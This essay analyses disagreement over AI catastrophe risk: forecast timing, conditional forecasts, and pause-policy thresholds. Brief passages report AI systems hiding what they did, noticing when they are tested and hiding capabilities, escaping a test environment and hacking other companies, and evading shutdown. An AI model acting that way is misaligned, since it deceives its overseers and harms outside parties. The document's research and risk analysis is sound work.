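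Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, much like those FRI gave its expert panel. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes a person five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

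Each person estimated how likely the scenarios were, then forecast the American economy both overall and under each scenario. The table shows each group's medians. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the overall forecast and the second is the forecast under rapid progress.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Yearly GDP growth, 2045–49 | Adults working or looking for work, 2050 | Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 |
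|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 2.5%, 3.5% | 58.3%, 55% | 75%, 80% |
| AI experts | 15% | 3%, 5.3% | 60%, 54% | 75%, 80% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 2.5%, 4% | 58.2%, 54.6% | 74.5%, 75% |
| Public | 19% | 2.8%, 4.5% | 60%, 57.7% | 75%, 80% |

The economists gave an average probability of 61% to moderate or rapid AI progress, but their overall growth forecast was barely above the recent rate of 2.4%. Many argued that new technology takes decades to affect productivity, as electricity and personal computers did. Others expected an ageing population, trade wars or shortages of energy and chips to offset the gains.

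Even the forecasts that assume rapid progress are for levels of growth and wealth concentration that the United States has seen before. Its economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, and the richest 10% last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939. No group's median forecast came close to the 30% annual growth that some economists have discussed.

The gap between economists' and AI experts' growth forecasts for 2045–49 widens from 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points when both groups assume rapid AI progress. If they disagreed mainly about the pace of AI, the gap should narrow. But the scenario fixes only what AI can do in 2030. An AI expert might assume another 15 years of rapid progress after that while an economist assumes a slowdown, so the wider gap could still be partly about pace. The forecasts for 2025–29 avoid this problem, but that period ends before the scenario's date.

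Growth forecasts are also a poor guide to how dangerous people think AI is. Some economists said that unrest or an existential catastrophe could reduce GDP in the rapid scenario, so a low forecast may come from someone who is very worried. According to a shorter summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some of the respondents who forecast the fastest growth thought GDP might stop being a useful measure, and a few thought the United States might no longer exist.

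### Whether economists disagree about AI or about its effects

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by dividing up the variance (spread) in their respondents' forecasts. In economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, about 84% of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress was. Disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress therefore made up about 2% of the total disagreement.

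That 2% depends heavily on how much difference the economists expect AI to make. In the paper's method, the variance due to disagreement about likelihood works out as

> variance of people's probabilities of rapid progress × (average growth if progress is rapid − average growth if it isn't)²

The economists on average expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth in 2030. Two economists who both expected that effect, but put the probability of rapid progress at 10% and 30%, would differ by 0.2 points in their overall growth forecasts.

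The paper's appendix has an invented example in which AI matters more. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, and the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Both expect growth of around 2% otherwise. Disagreement about likelihood contributes 11% of the variance and disagreement about effects only 3%. Dates matter much more among people who expect AI to change a lot, as was also the case with A and B, the invented pair whose timing share was 88% or 7%. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect explosive growth, but few of them are in this sample.

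Nearly two-thirds of the 16.1% comes from disagreement about growth if AI progress is slow or moderate, so it isn't about advanced AI and could be about trade or immigration. The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of the two is more likely as disagreement about effects. A rough correction based on the published medians would raise the share due to the pace of AI from 2% to perhaps 10%.

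A shorter version of the survey, which FRI gave to its expert panel in February 2026, supports the paper's conclusion. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as high as in the main study, but the median growth forecast for 2030 was the same 2.5%. The median forecast for 2050 was higher, at 3% rather than 2.5%. Economists can therefore differ widely on how fast AI will progress and still make similar growth forecasts, at least for the near future.

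### Why conditional forecasts are hard to interpret

**People find it hard to assume something they think is unlikely.** A superforecaster who doubts that AI can replace researchers has to imagine a world in which much of their reasoning was wrong. They may picture the mildest scenario that fits the description, or give nearly the same forecast as they would without the assumption. Karger and colleagues suggest that their respondents' forecasts may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

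Some answers also contradicted each other. For example, a person can't consistently give rapid progress a high probability and a very wide range of outcomes, then give a narrow range overall. Depending on the question, Karger and colleagues dropped 6–16% of economists' forecasts from the variance calculation for this reason, and 22–42% of the public's. (Some of these people may have had consistent beliefs that the curves fitted to their answers described badly.)

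**The condition is also evidence about other things.** In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. A forecaster might say yes because a bad economy helps the Democrats win, even if electing them does no harm.

Someone told to assume AGI in 2028 may infer that present methods were enough to build it, that no government stopped the companies and that safety researchers had little time. If told to assume 2090, they might infer a long international pause. So a conditional forecast doesn't isolate the effect of the date, and two people given the same date may infer different things from it.

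If two people still disagree widely about risk after both assume that the same AI arrives on the same date, different arrival dates can't explain the remaining disagreement. But if they then agree, dates may not fully explain their original disagreement, because the assumption may have changed their other beliefs too. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, couldn't assume strong AGI in 2030 without also giving up their model.

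**Most conditional forecasts can never be scored.** If the condition doesn't come true, nobody can say whether the forecast was right, and prediction markets have to refund the bets. The economists' average estimate implies an 86% chance that their forecasts for the rapid scenario can't be scored. A forecast of extinction given AGI is even harder to score, because AGI will arrive at most once and nobody would be left to record that the forecast was correct.

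Researchers can at least study how people respond when they learn the result of a test. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a trial that tested whether language models help novices with laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with language models to complete the three main tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had just the internet.

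Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. They estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Compared with the first survey, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of their answers to conditional questions about future trials became much narrower. But they had also seen each other's forecasts, which may have narrowed the range as much as the results did.

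Forecasters also assumed that a later trial would find a 25% success rate with language models and 5% without. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7%. If someone runs that trial and gets that result, Parry and colleagues could check whether the forecasters raise their estimates to about 0.7%. That would show whether people can predict their own reactions, but it would provide little evidence about whether 0.7% is the right number.

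### AI systems as conditional forecasters

Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. These systems could make conditional forecasts much easier to get. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI can answer any number of conditional questions at once. Several companies already sell this as a feature.

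It isn't clear how well AI systems answer conditional questions. FRI tested them about a year before Alexander's article and found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. FRI is working on a benchmark that should make this clearer within a few months.

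AI forecasters can give probabilities that contradict each other. If one gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 if it does, and only a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 overall, at least one answer must be wrong, because the first two imply a risk of at least 10%. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested language models' forecasts about stock returns by calculating how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against them. Irrelevant details could make the inconsistency ten times worse. The forecasts were also less consistent when the events had more logical connections, and a full set of questions about AI dates, capabilities and harms has many.

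Some of this inconsistency can be corrected. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had an AI forecaster answer groups of related questions, then trained a second model to read its reasoning on all of them and revise the probabilities together. This reduced inconsistencies by 82–90% and improved the forecaster's accuracy score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. But Yuan and colleagues tested simpler relationships, such as whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%, not conditional forecasts.

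AI forecasters might also help separate the effect of a condition from the information it carries. In the election example, an AI could make a separate forecast for each combination of the election result, the state of the economy beforehand and whether the country is at war. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but manageable for an AI. Someone could then compare cases that differ only in who wins. For AI risk, they could vary AGI's arrival date while keeping regulation and the state of safety research the same.

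FRI is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to test whether such forecasts are any good. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with history. An AI that can predict the effect of a change in Freeciv may still be poor at predicting the effect of AGI, but the game could at least show how much harder causal questions are to forecast than ordinary ones.

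AI progress has been unusually hard to forecast. Alexander says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it has since done so. A conditional question partly avoids this problem because it supplies the date AGI arrives. But the forecaster still has to predict what happens afterward, and neither people nor AI systems have a track record on that.

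## Whether risk estimates drew together as advanced AI came to seem nearer

In a conditional forecast, people imagine that advanced AI is near. Between 2022 and 2026, many forecasters came to believe that it was, which allows another test of the timing view. If the two sides disagreed mainly about when advanced AI would arrive, sceptics who came to expect it sooner should also have raised their estimates of the risk by 2100.

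Suppose a concerned researcher gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving by 2100 and puts the risk if it arrives (the conditional risk) at 20%, for an overall risk of 19%. A sceptic puts the chance of arrival at 20% and the conditional risk at 15%, for an overall risk of 3%. If the sceptic sees progress and raises the chance of arrival to 90%, their overall estimate should rise to 13.5%, closing most of the gap. But if the sceptic's conditional risk is only 0.5%, the same change raises their overall estimate from 0.1% to 0.45%, and the researcher's is still about 40 times as high.

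Each of the four explanations predicts something different for 2022 to 2026.

| Explanation | What should have happened to estimates of the risk by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Different dates | Sceptics who moved their dates earlier raised their estimates, so the ratio between the two sides shrank |
| Different definitions of advanced AI | Estimates moved closer as everyone got to know the same systems, whether or not dates changed |
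| Different harms | Little changed, because nearer AI doesn't alter which harm a person has in mind |
| Different models of AI and society | Dates moved closer but estimates stayed apart, except where people saw new evidence of how AI or institutions behave |

The test is weak for sceptics who already expected advanced AI this century. The sceptical group in 2023 put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90%, so moving its expected arrival from 2085 to 2045 would barely change their risk estimate under the simple formula. The extra 40 years of exposure would raise their estimate only if they think the danger builds up year by year.

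### How the near-term forecasts turned out

Superforecasters, who made up most of the sceptical group, had good reason to move their dates. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the results. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
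|---|---|---|
| Score that AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts also did badly, but they gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The two groups disagreed about pace, but much less than they disagreed about extinction risk, where their estimates differed by a factor of eight.

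Forecasters underestimated some technologies, but they overestimated carbon removal. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumes nothing will change. The sceptics in 2023 had started by observing that the world usually changes slowly, which was a good guide to most of the tournament's questions but a bad one to those about AI.

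People who forecast the short-range questions well were no more or less worried about the long run than people who forecast them badly. But the accuracy score combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so it can't show whether the people who foresaw AI's progress were more worried than the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared accuracy with risk estimates from 2022, which people gave before they knew how the questions would turn out. The comparison therefore can't show whether being wrong about AI changed anyone's view of the danger.

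Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

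| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's task-completion time horizon, at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
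| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind | AI researchers in December 2024: median of about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd himself had given a Millennium Prize solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The panel's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. On near-term progress, the leaders have been closer to the truth so far. (Todd picked the forecasts he compared and graded his own, so his article is less systematic than the scoring of the tournament.)

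Todd and most other forecasters did correctly expect AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. A sceptic whose low risk estimate rests on the belief that society changes slowly could therefore accept every row of the table and see no reason to revise that estimate.

### How people's dates moved

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel answered the same question about AI's impact in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. The question used the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies from 1 to 10. Credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The table shows the average level people expected AI to reach by 2040.

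| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same people answered each time, so the changes can't come from a change in who answered. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 levels, while the gap between experts and the public grew. Most people (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

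We would expect people who think advanced AI is coming sooner to predict a larger impact by a fixed year. But the scale measures how much a technology matters, and agriculture ranks high on it for reasons unrelated to danger. A superforecaster could move AI from level 7 to level 9 because they now expect it to cure most diseases.

Experts and superforecasters also seem to have converged on when AGI will arrive. In a 2022 tournament, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. In the 2026 panel, the median superforecaster expected AGI three years earlier than the median expert. The comparison is loose because different people answered different questions. But if it is roughly right, the timing view implies that most of the gap in risk estimates between experts and superforecasters should have closed by now.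 Nobody seems to have published a survey that would check this.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025, then to earlier ones in 2026. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder more than a year earlier, and Eli Lifland made a similar change. A commenter on the update noted that this put the forecasters between their original dates and the later ones they held at the end of 2025.

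| Forecast made | Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Three *AI 2027* authors | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
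| November 2026 | All the update's authors | Top-human-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The November change was large and came mainly from one piece of evidence. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

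They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending what staff report about their own productivity gave mid-2028. Keeping only the model's simulations that matched the new speed-up gave a median of February 2027. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use data from the same company, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall acceleration of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

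Kokotajlo and his colleagues were already worried, however, and presumably thought AGI very likely to arrive by 2100. Moving their AGI dates from 2030 to 2027 should hardly affect their estimates of the risk by 2100, unless they think the lost years of preparation matter a great deal. The test requires repeated date and risk estimates from the same sceptics.

### The few repeated estimates of risk

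Very few such people are on record. In the summer of 2022, all eleven sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. By the spring of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, their median estimate for existential catastrophe was 0.1%. This is mild evidence that impressive AI did not by itself alarm them. But it covers less than a year, ends before most of the progress that Todd describes, and doesn't show whether they had changed their dates for advanced AI. There seems to have been no later round with the same people.

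AI Impacts has repeated its survey of AI researchers, though not with a fixed panel, and the 2023 round recruited from six conferences and journals instead of two. Between 2022 and 2023 the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, while the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome stayed at 5%. Respondents gave that estimate on the assumption that such AI would exist, so it measured conditional risk. The timing view predicts no change in conditional risk, but so does any explanation on which the researchers had simply learned that AI was nearer.

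Paul Christiano is the clearest case of an individual who gave two risk estimates, the second after he had come to expect advanced AI sooner. On 9 September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). Ten weeks later, he told an interviewer that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He said one thing that had changed was that AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

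The rise may be smaller than it looks. His September estimate of 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms, so his November phrase would nearly fit it. Part of the rise could also come from timing, since "the next year" started ten weeks later in November. His September figures imply a yearly risk of about 6% in the second and third years, so starting the year ten weeks later would raise his 4% to about 4.4%.

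He did not give a number we would need to work out how much of the rest is due to dates. In November he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if the industry didn't slow down. If all of the 10% comes through superintelligence, and we ignore the chance of a slowdown, his estimate of the risk given superintelligence is about 30%. The table shows two histories that would fit his statements equally well.

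| | Chance of superintelligence within a year, September | Conditional risk, September | Chance within a year, November | Conditional risk, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only his dates changed | 13% | 30% | 33% | 30% |
| Only his view of the danger changed | 33% | 12% | 33% | 30% |

In his September statement, he said only that full automation of AI research could take from several months to several years. The reasons he gave in November are about speed, which favours the first row. He also remains pessimistic about control. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

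Christiano's example can't settle whether the two sides converge, because he was never a sceptic and because a one-year risk depends on dates far more than a risk by 2100 does. Someone who is certain that superintelligence will arrive by 2060, and who puts the risk at 30% once it does, will always answer 30% for 2100. Their answer for the next twelve months could still rise from 1% to 10% within one autumn if they came to expect superintelligence sooner.

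Geoffrey Hinton's risk estimate hardly changed. It had been 10–20%, and on 9 September he told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

### What laboratory researchers said in September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September prompted many people at AI companies to state their personal views. Several stressed that they weren't speaking for their employers.

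| Person | Date | Harm | Probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic | 8 September | AI "could kill us all" | None given | End of the decade |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | 9 September | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | Next decade |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | 9 September | Extinction | Didn't know | None given |
| Anna Wang, Anthropic | 9 September | Risks from AI that improves itself | None given | None given |
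| Paul Christiano, joining OpenAI's board | 9 September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 4% and 15% | One year and three years |

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

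Christiano's 15% over three years is his estimate of the chance that people lose control of AI, which they could survive, so it isn't directly comparable to Hubinger's 10% over ten years. If Christiano thought half of such losses of control would kill everyone, his estimate of extinction risk over three years would be 7.5%.

Dates matter to these researchers, though their stated reasons depend on dates less than one might expect. Maxwell reports that Hubinger considers current risks low, so nearly all of his 10% must come from future systems, and it would shrink if he expected them after 2036. But according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), the reason he gave was that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. Wang made the same complaint about the whole field. The lack of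 a plan raises the risk from superintelligence whenever it arrives, and raises it more the sooner it arrives, so dates and danger are hard to separate even in one person's explanation.

### Other reasons for estimates to change

Public statements about AI risk come from people who choose to speak. When millions of people have read about a colleague's resignation, worried staff have an occasion to post, while someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has little to gain by saying so that week. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he expected many colleagues would too. Wang called Coxon's view common among her peers. Neither gave a count of how many colleagues agreed. Zeteo remarked that the researchers seemed to have known about the danger for a long time and held back. If so, they began speaking more openly in September, and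 their private estimates may have been the same a year earlier.

In November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). But a researcher who puts the risk at 2% could share that policy preference with one who puts it at 50%, so the result doesn't show that their risk estimates had drawn together.

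Nearer AI can also bring a stronger policy response. Someone might put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act. If news leads them to expect advanced AI ten years sooner and also raises their estimated chance of government action from 20% to 60%, their overall risk estimate falls from 17% to 11%. Something similar happened in the 2023 study, where three concerned participants lowered their estimates because governments had begun to take notice. A sceptic who comes to expect advanced AI sooner without raising their risk estimate may therefore have become more worried about the technology and more confident about the response.

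Forecast dates also depend on the response people expect. The AI Futures Project's new forecasts and Christiano's one-in-three estimate both assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A reader who expects governments to intervene could accept both and still expect superintelligence in the 2030s.

People also have new evidence about how AI systems behave. Christiano's September statement gives two separate reasons for alarm. The first is that automated research could speed up progress very soon. The second is that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents show that this is more than theoretical. This second concern is a change in conditional risk, and it came in the same months as the change in expected dates.

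Dates play a smaller part in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher with over fifteen years in the field. The researcher grants that language models need far more data than people do and learn only superficially after deployment, and had expected the technology to mature into something limited and safe. They no longer think these weaknesses limit the danger much. The problem they consider overlooked is that models increasingly detect when people are watching, so tests reveal little about how the models would act unobserved, and the models will seem better aligned than they are.

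The sceptics in 2023 asked for this kind of evidence because they distrusted arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour happen. If their estimates have risen since, the incidents may explain more of the rise than the sense that advanced AI is nearer. To separate these causes, researchers would have to ask the same people every year when they expect advanced AI to arrive, how large the risk would be if it arrived in a stated year, and how large they think the overall risk is by 2100. The expert panel would be a natural group to ask.

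### Where the 2023 crux stands

The best shared crux in the adversarial collaboration was whether METR or a similar group would conclude, by the end of 2030, that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. No evaluator seems to have clearly reached that conclusion yet, and four years remain. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes work towards answering the question, including better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control and a first comprehensive assessment of near-term risk across the industry.

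Rapid progress since 2023 makes a positive finding more likely than it seemed then, but Blake and Yael, the pair with the median result, expected such a finding to widen the gap between them. A negative finding may not narrow the gap much either. If models can recognise a test, they may also be able to hide what they can do, so a negative finding in 2030 may reassure Yael less than she expected in 2023.

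## Why people with the same dates can want different policies

Anthropic has announced that AI may be close to recursive self-improvement. According to Scientific American, the company thinks this could make people more likely to lose control of AI, and wants the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), critics attack the company for pursuing recursive self-improvement. Both sides think it could be near and dangerous, so a disagreement about dates can't explain why Anthropic is working towards it and its critics object.

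### A threshold for acting

To get from a forecast to a decision, a person also has to judge what acting would achieve and what it would cost. A simple rule combines them:

> act now if p × L > C

Here *p* is the probability that, if people wait, dangerous AI will arrive before a safeguard is ready. *L* is the loss that the safeguard would avoid, on average, if ready in time, and *C* is the cost of acting now. Acting now is justified if *p* exceeds the action threshold, *C*/*L*.

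Suppose dangerous AI would have a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a safeguard would remove that chance, so L is $100 billion. One person puts p at 20% and another puts it at 50%. If the safeguard costs $5 billion, the threshold is 5% and both should adopt it. If it costs $30 billion, the threshold is 30% and only the second person should. If it costs $60 billion, the threshold is 60% and neither should. Their disagreement about dates changes what they should do only when the threshold lies between 20% and 50%.

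Suppose both put p at 50%, but one of them thinks that dangerous AI would carry a 1% chance of the damage instead of 10%. That person's L is only $10 billion, so the $30 billion safeguard has a threshold of 300%, and no arrival date would be early enough to justify it. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the two groups' conditional risks for powerful AI differed by a factor of about 170, so the sceptics' threshold for any given safeguard would be about 170 times as high. They could still support a cheap safeguard, since a 0.13% chance of losing eight billion people is equivalent to about 10 million expected deaths.

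People also differ widely in how much risk they will accept. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's example of a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month. A company that stayed at the cap for a year would carry a risk of about 11%, and three such companies would carry a combined risk of about 30%. If one month counts as one flight, the cap is 100,000 times the limit Huw Price borrowed from aviation. A study of 272 experts, reported by MIT Sloan, found that catastrophic risks from AI are far above standard thresholds for tolerable risk.

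A survey can separate the risk people would accept from the risk they expect by asking about both. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, found that 61% of the national security practitioners it surveyed put the probability of catastrophe at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. If two practitioners both put the probability at 10%, one with a limit of 5% would be counted in that 61% and one with a limit of 20% would not.

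### What slowing down would cost

In the survey of AI researchers that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That figure combines two policies with different drawbacks. A researcher who puts p at 40% might support a modest slowdown, for which their threshold is 10%, and reject a complete stop, for which it is 60%. Most Americans in the CBS News poll make the same distinction. The survey figure also doesn't show whether support varies with when people expect AI to arrive. To find out, researchers would have to compare each person's preferred policy with their expected arrival date, and separately with their estimate of conditional risk, since people who expect AI soon may also think it more dangerous.

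Building the means to slow down AI research is a smaller commitment than slowing it down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. Someone who wants a pause next month could sign this, and so could someone who thinks a pause will probably never be necessary but wants the tools as a precaution.

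The downside of a pause depends largely on what rivals do. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an objection from the Trump administration: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. From those figures, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* concludes that the leader has room for about a year of delay. Someone who thinks the true lead is two months would see a year's pause as giving up the lead, even if they agreed about when superintelligence would otherwise arrive.

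*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models what happens if both sides race, if only the leader pauses and uses the time for safety research, and if both pause and keep to the agreement.

| Policy | Probability of global catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| Only the leader pauses | 29% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

The levels depend on the risks the model assumes, so a sceptic has no reason to accept the 80%. But the differences between rows show how much can depend on trust. A person who expects China to comply would compare the first row with the third or fourth, and one who expects it to cheat would look at the second. In the model, an agreement also becomes more fragile over time. A rival that broke it at the start would need 12 months to catch up, but one that broke it after 24 months of compliance would need less than six.

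Even people who want to slow down can doubt that an agreement is possible. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that they favoured a slower pace but worried whether an international agreement was feasible.

### Lead time

Lead time is how long a safeguard takes to put in place. A new inspection agency might need four years to win legislative approval, hire staff and learn its job, while a company can stop a training run in an afternoon.

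An earlier arrival date doesn't always strengthen the case for acting. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord divides one of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts by US presidential term. The forecast gives a 28% chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work arrives this term, 35% next term, and 37% later. (Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier.) Suppose an inspection agency would be ready by the end of this term if work started now, and by the end of the next if the government waited.

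| AI arrives | Probability | Agency, if work starts now | Agency, if the government waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| This term | 28% | Too late | Too late |
| Next term | 35% | Ready | Too late |
| Later | 37% | Ready | Ready |

Starting now makes a difference only in the middle row, so the figure to compare with the threshold is 35%, not the 63% chance that AI arrives before a delayed agency is ready. The simple rule is accurate only when a safeguard started now is sure to be ready in time. A person who became certain that AI would arrive this term should lose interest in the agency, just like someone certain that it would arrive in 2080.

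That person might instead support a faster measure, such as a pause. Paul Christiano wants one until alignment and security are much better, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A pause can also give slower safeguards time to work, by moving AI's arrival from the first row of the table to the second. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, Sam Altman also suggested that AI development may have to be paced so that society has time to harden itself against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

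People with the same dates can also disagree about whether there will be a warning. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' forecasts implied that a deadly global catastrophe was five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress was dangerous because it left less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to require protection before anything killed 10% of the world's population. If they are right, waiting is less harmful than the table suggests, provided the warning comes before the lead time runs out.

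### Harm to people in the future

Some people give a harm less weight the later it happens, which economists call discounting. The table shows a safeguard whose threshold is 5% when harms at every date count equally, and how that threshold rises for someone who pays for the safeguard today but discounts later harms by 1% or 3% a year.

| Harm happens in | Threshold at 1% a year | Threshold at 3% a year |
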